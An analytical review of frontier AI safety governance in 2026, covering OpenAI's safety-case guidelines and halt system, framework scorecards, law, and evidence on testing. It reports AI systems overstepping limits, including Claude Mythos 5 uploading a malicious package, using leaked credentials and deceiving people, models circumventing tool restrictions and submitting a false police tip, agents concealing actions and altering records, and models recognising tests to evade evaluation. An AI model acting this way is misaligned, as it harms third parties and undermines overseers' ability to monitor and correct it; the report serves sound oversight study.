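OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The part on operations includes the dissent report and the vetoes. It also requires a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. This matters because a company could otherwise keep relying on an argument it knew to be wrong.

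The technical part includes alignment training and containment. In alignment training, people and automated tools check the training data, AI agents look for badly designed tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and staff watch for signs that a model knows it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Containment means securing both the isolated environment in which a model runs and the research systems around it, then attacking them continuously to find weaknesses. OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do during training, testing and internal use, so that investigators can rely on the records later.

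The third layer is monitoring. The monitors should catch as many cases of known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within its time limit, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI's August procedure had relied on staff to pause the run. The new rule is much safer, although a tired engineer could still acknowledge an alert without investigating it properly.

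After a serious incident, researchers would repeat or vary parts of the training to find out how the bad behaviour arose. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions after the investigation. It set no deadline for finishing the investigation, so the public could wait a long time without OpenAI breaking the rule.

### Reviews between stages and the 35-second halt

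OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies similar ideas to the whole life of a model. It requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model. Before and during staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it also has to deal with misuse by large numbers of people.

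Reviews between stages fill a gap in the older framework, which concentrated on release. Many of the incidents of 2026 happened before release, and a review at the first transition lets someone object before thousands of employees depend on the model. Outsiders could more easily judge these reviews if OpenAI published how many models had failed one or been delayed, because reviews that never stop or delay a model may be a formality.

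Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitors find that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the work, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

OpenAI stops runs with a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. This design addresses the failed shutdown in September.

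The 35-second halting time starts when a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene. In September the alarm alone took up to 15 minutes, about 25 times as long. Detection and decision therefore now account for nearly all of the delay, and further improvements will have to come from speeding them up. A company can measure its halting time in drills, but it has no sure way to learn how many incidents its monitors missed.

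### Whether safety cases should set the pace

OpenAI and Amodei want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong way to control the speed of AI development, at least for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it can.

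Westover first imagines a magic box that detects without error whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even then, Westover argues, companies shouldn't wait for the box to detect danger before slowing down. Thieves could steal the methods for building a model that was too dangerous to deploy. A company that waits until the last moment may also find that it can't slow down as well as it expected. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by stopping now. Companies might also avoid tests that could produce alarming results, which would leave the public with less information.

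Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to give in to that pressure, so that companies would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also favour some companies over others. Westover worries less that auditing might hold companies back for too long and let an adversary overtake them.

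The project would prefer rules that do not depend on judging a particular model. One would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. Another would limit the computing power they use for that research, for instance to 10% of the level at the end of 2026.

Others think safety cases are useful even though the methods are immature. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that safety cases can help show decision-makers whether an AI system is safe and could support the promises companies made in Seoul. They acknowledge open questions about the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support outside organisations that can examine them, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

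A written case has an advantage over an executive's judgment because other people can find the mistakes in it. A waiting period doesn't have this advantage. It slows everyone down, but after six months a company can use a dangerous model as freely as a safe one. Westover does not object to risk assessment itself and wants researchers to develop a proper science of it. Companies would probably learn more about assessing risk by writing real cases and seeing some of them fail.

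OpenAI's guidelines also avoid part of the first objection, because they apply before a reinforcement learning run continues, much earlier than deployment, and treat the security of the research systems as part of the case. They are more vulnerable to the second objection than the system Westover criticizes, because OpenAI's own executives decide whether the case is good enough. If outside auditors would give in to commercial pressure, there is little reason to expect more resistance from executives whose company loses money with every week of delay.

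It therefore seems sensible to combine safety cases with a waiting rule or a limit on computing power. The rule or limit could provide time without anyone having to settle whether a model is safe, and safety cases could guide what companies do with that time. Lifland would rather give government officials the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the risks for the public, even though he expects disputed judgments about blocking to be unavoidable in the present state of the science.

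### Safeguards that companies switch off internally

On 29 September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI warned at a briefing in Washington that companies often run their most powerful models without key safeguards. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan thought that models may not have gone through much safety testing before staff use them, and that companies' published tests might not represent the conditions in which the models run. He said this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he did not name one.

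The companies had already confirmed much of this. Gioino notes that OpenAI has admitted deliberately leaving safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems. However, these statements are about tests and do not show how often staff use models without safeguards in ordinary work.

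OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". This is a good reason to remove refusals and filters, because a test of hacking ability is useless if the model refuses to hack. It doesn't justify going without monitoring, because a monitor that alerts staff doesn't make a model seem less capable. Staff should also watch more closely when a test invites more dangerous behaviour.

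Chan and Manning also doubted that companies could always reconstruct what had happened. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and change the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI's guidelines propose records that nobody can alter, which would help against tampering, but investigators would still have to rely on some kind of tool to review millions of lines of text.

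The written rules on internal use still have gaps. In May, OpenAI published a document explaining how it complies with Californian and European law. It covers models in internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they get around oversight. The November account goes further by requiring a review before staff use a model. Outsiders still lack a list of the safeguards that must stay on during every internal test, with the reason for each exception.

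### Objections from staff

Employees usually learn about a problem long before the public does, so it matters whether they can object safely. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants.

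That same month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. They argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

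The letter gives only one side of a dispute, and outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. But the effect it describes could weaken the September guidelines, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A dissent report is of little use if its author thinks a convincing one might get them fired. Clear rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would also help the company, which could then punish a real leak without frightening other staff.

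### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

Embedded evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers in the same way. Under Amodei's proposed law, they would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Lifland supports this, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

A team from METR now has this kind of access at Anthropic. METR's findings so far cover weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring and how fast its models are improving. They do not cover whether Anthropic was right to train or deploy a particular model, which is the decision that embedded evaluators are best placed to assess.

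OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. The three dismissed researchers feared that the company would use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that are to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees. OpenAI has set rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

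The rules on publication are probably the most important, because embedded evaluators cannot veto a release at either company. They can influence a decision by persuading the people who make it, or by telling the public afterwards. A company needs time to fix a security hole before anyone describes it, but if it could also delay or remove an unwelcome conclusion, the evaluators would have little influence. Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access, which is one reason to put that access into law.

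## How outside graders score the commitments for precision

Most critics lack an employee's access to AI companies, so they can judge only what the companies publish. Several groups have scored this material and found that companies explain reasonably well who does what, but seldom name a number, a date or a result that would force them to act.

### Three scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each question where its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, supported a yes.

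In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of twelve frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

The third scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), is from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six subjects. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. The subject closest to planning is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and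 its support for outside researchers.

| Company | White House promises met (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Planning grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | F |
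| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D | F |
| G42 | – | 24% | – | – |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | – | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F | F |

The eight other White House signatories ranged from IBM at 53% to Apple at 13%, and the average for all 16 was 53%.

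### Promises that are hard to fail

The high scores in the first column partly reflect how little some of the commitments required. The companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, so Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

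Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or about 76%. That is low for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. Many of the White House promises were badly written by the standard the UK government had proposed for thresholds, which was that informed observers should agree.

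Other scores are easy to misread too. On the security of model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. But the companies had not promised to publish evidence of their security, so a zero may only mean that a company did not disclose its precautions. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio received full marks. The study also has no baseline from before the promises, so it cannot show whether they changed what the companies did.

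### What the frameworks contain

The safety frameworks contain many of the same elements. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Seven described how the company would draw out a model's full ability during tests.

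METR recorded only whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues scored how much each element committed the company to, and their median score was 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. None scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard that safeguards must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI puts rough numbers on the harm it worries about but does not say what probability of that harm it would accept.

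Companies did better on procedure, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, so companies could close many of the gaps by adopting what others already do. The exception is risk analysis, where such a company would score only 28% and the methods may not exist yet.

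SaferAI based its criteria on a procedure that its own staff had helped write. It meant the criteria as an aspiration, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that the company did a third of what it reasonably could. SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which the researchers disclose. A larger problem is that the method gives companies credit for setting a threshold, even one that is far too high.

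The scores also describe frameworks from 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and Meta has added an illustrative 40% pass mark for resisting jailbreaks about biological weapons, a kind of number that none of the frameworks had then. The mark is precise, but a model could pass even if more than half of the attacks succeeded.

### The grades for planning

None of the nine companies got better than a D+ for existential safety. The expert reviewers wrote that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the others only because of their research and their help for outside researchers.

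These grades reflect whether reviewers thought a plan would work, as well as how precise it was. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and another objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A company could therefore publish a plan full of dates and numbers and still get a poor grade. The framework grades are more relevant to precision. In those, reviewers complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), made a similar complaint about measurable thresholds.

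The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though not its scores, so its framework grades do not independently confirm SaferAI's. The two groups still marked Anthropic differently, at 34% and B-. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in between, but most critics thought the rewrite weakened its promises, so the difference probably comes from how strictly each group marks. The companies' ranking is therefore more informative than their marks.

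The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every subject. A few indicators have little to do with safe practice. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

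### Changes that companies do not announce

A precise commitment is worth less if the company can quietly make it vaguer. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether readers would learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision.

Zhu could test the companies' published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 significant changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes and described another 34% only in general terms, for instance by saying that some class of requirement had become less prescriptive. The share of changes either omitted or described only in general terms ranged from 48% in Google's latest revision to 86% in Microsoft's. Anthropic explained the reasons for its February 2026 rewrite at length, but its account still omitted or generalized 58 of the 86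 changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, for example, set a threshold at AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". Version 3.0 drops the factor and the years and refers only to "historical rates", yet Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened or removed, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the staff who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

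Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, weakenings and removals make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, but excluding these mixed changes lowers the figure only to 70%.

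The main weakness is that no person other than Zhu checked the coding. Claude models did the first pass and all the later checks, which is a little awkward because the study includes Anthropic's own policy. Two of the models, checking a sample of 50 items, often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but agreed in 94% of cases on whether the company had mentioned it at all. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% from adding the two groups together.

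### Rewriting a sentence so that it could fail

Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, from 2025, the company's safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" after a release. Stelling and colleagues marked Google down for this because the previous version stated that the safety case "will be updated" and listed what the monitoring should draw on, including attempted misuse and continued testing.

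It is hard to imagine how Google could break this promise, because the word "may" allows it to do nothing. Even if the monitoring found a serious problem, someone would have to deem an update necessary, and the sentence does not specify who, by when or based on what result.

A version that could fail might read:

"Every 90 days after we release a model that has reached a critical level, an outside team chosen by our board will make 1,000 attempts to get past its safeguards. If more than 20 succeed, our head of safety will restrict the model to vetted customers within 14 days, until 20 or fewer attempts succeed in a new test. We will publish each result within 30 days."

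| What was missing | What the rewrite adds | How Google could now break it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | No more than 20 successes in 1,000 attempts | The team succeeds 35 times and the model stays on general sale |
| A date | A test every 90 days and action within 14 | Day 91 passes without a test |
| A named judge | An outside team counts, and the head of safety acts | Google's own product team does the counting |
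| A duty in place of "may" | "will restrict" | Google updates a document and changes nothing else |

The figure of 20 in the rewrite is invented, and a company would struggle to justify choosing it over 10 or 50. A team eager to please the company could also waste its attempts on tricks that everyone knows will fail. But outsiders could see the number and argue about it.

### Why companies prefer looser wording

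Microsoft sets its thresholds in words and defends them by saying they "offer important flexibility" while methods of assessing risk are still developing. Anthropic similarly stopped listing future safeguards because its lists had proved too rigid. The case for flexibility has some merit, because a benchmark that looked difficult when a company chose it may be easy for every new model a year later. A company that kept to the old number would then treat harmless models as dangerous.

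A company can correct a wrong threshold in public and explain why. xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, included specific thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version of the framework without them. xAI may have learned that the thresholds were too low, or it may have removed them because it had broken its own rule. Without an explanation, nobody outside the company can tell which.

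Companies also withhold details that could help attackers, as Anthropic does in its safety roadmap. This is a good reason not to publish a network map, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about the security of model weights could undermine it. But they also found that, for each of their security questions, at least one company published enough to earn the point. Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards the company uses. Most of what graders ask for is less sensitive than that. For example, knowing who approves a release or when the next test is due would help a thief very little.

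The third defence is that flexible rules are easier to improve. OpenAI expects its approach to keep evolving along with its models, its tests and the law. Zhu's figures give this some support, since companies added many commitments when they revised their frameworks. But they also loosened existing commitments about three times as often as they tightened them. Flexible rules are also easier to weaken, and a company under commercial pressure will not always choose the stricter version. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

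### Whether graders reward paperwork

A grader who reads only documents will favour companies that write good ones. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit, although most broader assessments put Google well ahead. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models earned the best score. Those companies may have better ideas, but it is also easier for a company to promise strict treatment of dangerous models if it is unlikely to build one soon.

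The events of 2026 are a stronger reason for doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best frameworks by both measures. OpenAI's models still broke out of a test environment in July, and Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations without bioweapon filters for 11 months. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence before either became public. In both cases the company had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it, and a grader could not have learned that from a framework, however carefully it was worded. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

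The documents still matter, because someone has to know what a company promised before they can check whether it did it. But checking requires access to information that companies do not publish, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside audits on that basis in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each already given METR access to their most capable internal models, for the first assessment to compare the risks of internal use across companies.

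### What the law adds

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Two sets of rules now cover part of the gap.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the framework carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research spends $1 million about every nine hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to decide whether it releases a model. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might matter more.

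Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A state lawyer could easily enforce the rewritten promise above by counting the tests, but nobody could easily prove that a company had violated the original. Because companies choose the wording of the promises that the state can fine them for breaking, the Californian law gives them a reason to write vaguely. The law also doesn't require anyone outside a company to test the company's claims. Charnock and colleagues still think companies have little incentive to mislead in the reports the law demands, because regulators can use these written records if the claims later prove false.

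The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send any update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, explaining how and why the text changed.

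Zhu found no sign so far that these duties have made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in revisions before 2026 and 67% in those since, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. At present, a company can give a good reason for revising its framework without mentioning half of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

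Some companies now keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which covers risk assessment, security, incident response and advice from outside experts. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework had been through four versions by July 2026, and Anthropic had removed the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the framework's list of changes against the old texts.

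A company with two documents can promise more in one than it could safely promise in the other, so the promise the public knows best may not be the one a regulator can enforce. If OpenAI broke a rule that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had followed the framework it wrote to comply with the law. The Code asks for measurable tiers for each risk a company identifies, but OpenAI's legal framework has none for manipulation, so it is hard to see how OpenAI satisfies the Code on this point.

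Governments are also still collecting looser promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

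The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 were not precise either, but they included a date by which each company had to publish a framework, so METR could later name the six companies that had not. By contrast, a Paris Call signatory that never arranges an outside test can say that none was appropriate.

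## Whether preparation runs ahead of the evidence

Some critics say companies claim to be ready when they cannot show that their safeguards work. Others say companies are preparing for dangers nobody has shown to exist. Both complaints could be right, because a company might have equally weak evidence that its model is under control and that the model could help anyone make a pathogen.

### Models that recognise a test

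Companies test a model's alignment mostly by putting it in an invented situation where it could cheat or lie and counting how often it does. The count is useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before they acted. The training reduced the share of tests in which one of them, o3, acted covertly from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could lower the figure without making them more honest.

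In March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* traced part of the problem to ordinary training. OpenAI examined o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. Earlier work had found that such remarks affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

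Recognising a test did not always make o3 behave better, and in several tests it misbehaved about as often at the end of the stage as at the start. In another test, which gave o3 a motive to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in that stage to 0.7% in the released model. Reasoning about graders and overseers also fell, from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had just stopped writing this reasoning down.

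The size of the error depends on how often a model recognises tests. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises one. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests and misbehaves in a share *m* of all of them, it misbehaves in *m*/(1 − *r*) of the tests it doesn't recognise. Apollo saw signs of recognition in Astra about 50% of the time. If *r* is 50%, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%, which is a tolerable error. If *r* is 95%, the same measured rate means a true rate of 20%. Researchers can easily underestimate *r*, because they mostly see the recognition that a model puts into words.

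In its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, it might become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Three months after the review, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved much less in its tests. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute cautioned that their own results might have been affected by the model recognising that it was being tested.

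METR's reasoning is sound as long as better alignment and better concealment would produce the same test scores. Good results make the worry worse, though, so a company could never refute it by testing, which is unsatisfying. Researchers need another kind of evidence to tell alignment from concealment, such as a model's internal workings or its behaviour in real use.

### Abilities that are harder to measure

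METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Such tests are expensive to build because people have to do the tasks too. Having two people each attempt fifty 27-hour tasks would alone take 2,700 hours of skilled work, and the tasks might be too easy a few months later.

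Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason for the gap, according to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), is that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are not. Pachocki concedes that it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable OpenAI's models are.

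Even the measurable part is less exact than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours might be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly, but a poor basis for judging whether a particular model is safely below a threshold.

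A passed test is also weak evidence about the next generation. In a hypothetical example, an attacker must get ten steps right to carry out a cyberattack. The current model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, so it completes the attack in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6^10). If the company runs the test 100 times, it has a better than even chance of seeing no successes, and it may report that the model cannot carry out the attack. The next model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and completes the attack in 35% of attempts. If the company had planned to start building safeguards when the score reached 10%, it would find the score already well past that threshold.

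Companies can reduce this problem by scoring each step separately, which would have shown 60% and given some warning. They can also test unfinished versions of the new model during training. Google's alert thresholds serve the same purpose, but if a model improved enough between two tests, it would pass both an alert threshold and the critical level above it at once.

### Incidents that testing did not predict

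Companies' own reports are the strongest evidence that they do not know how their models will behave. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. By then it had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed everything was a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

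This is the opposite of the usual worry about test recognition. A model that has spent much of its training in simulations may take the real world for another simulation, or at least treat it as one when that is convenient. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

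Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means.

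The UK's AI Security Institute had similar trouble with Mythos 5 in tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that the model had used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code.

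All of these were hacking exercises, and in September Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A month later it described milder cases that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
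- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- using link shorteners to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary, says the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most cases Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but recognised that users give unclear instructions every day. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

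One of the forms was on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. A Claude model submitted a false tip there on 18 July, and Anthropic took more than two months to find out, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have wasted police time, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because Anthropic might be just as slow to notice a harmful action.

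Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely agrees with the critics here. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence for doubting the dangers comes from biology, where companies have promised the most. Most of their thresholds for weapons concern people with little training, so it matters whether a model helps such people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question.

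Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

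The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors that beginners could not easily recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

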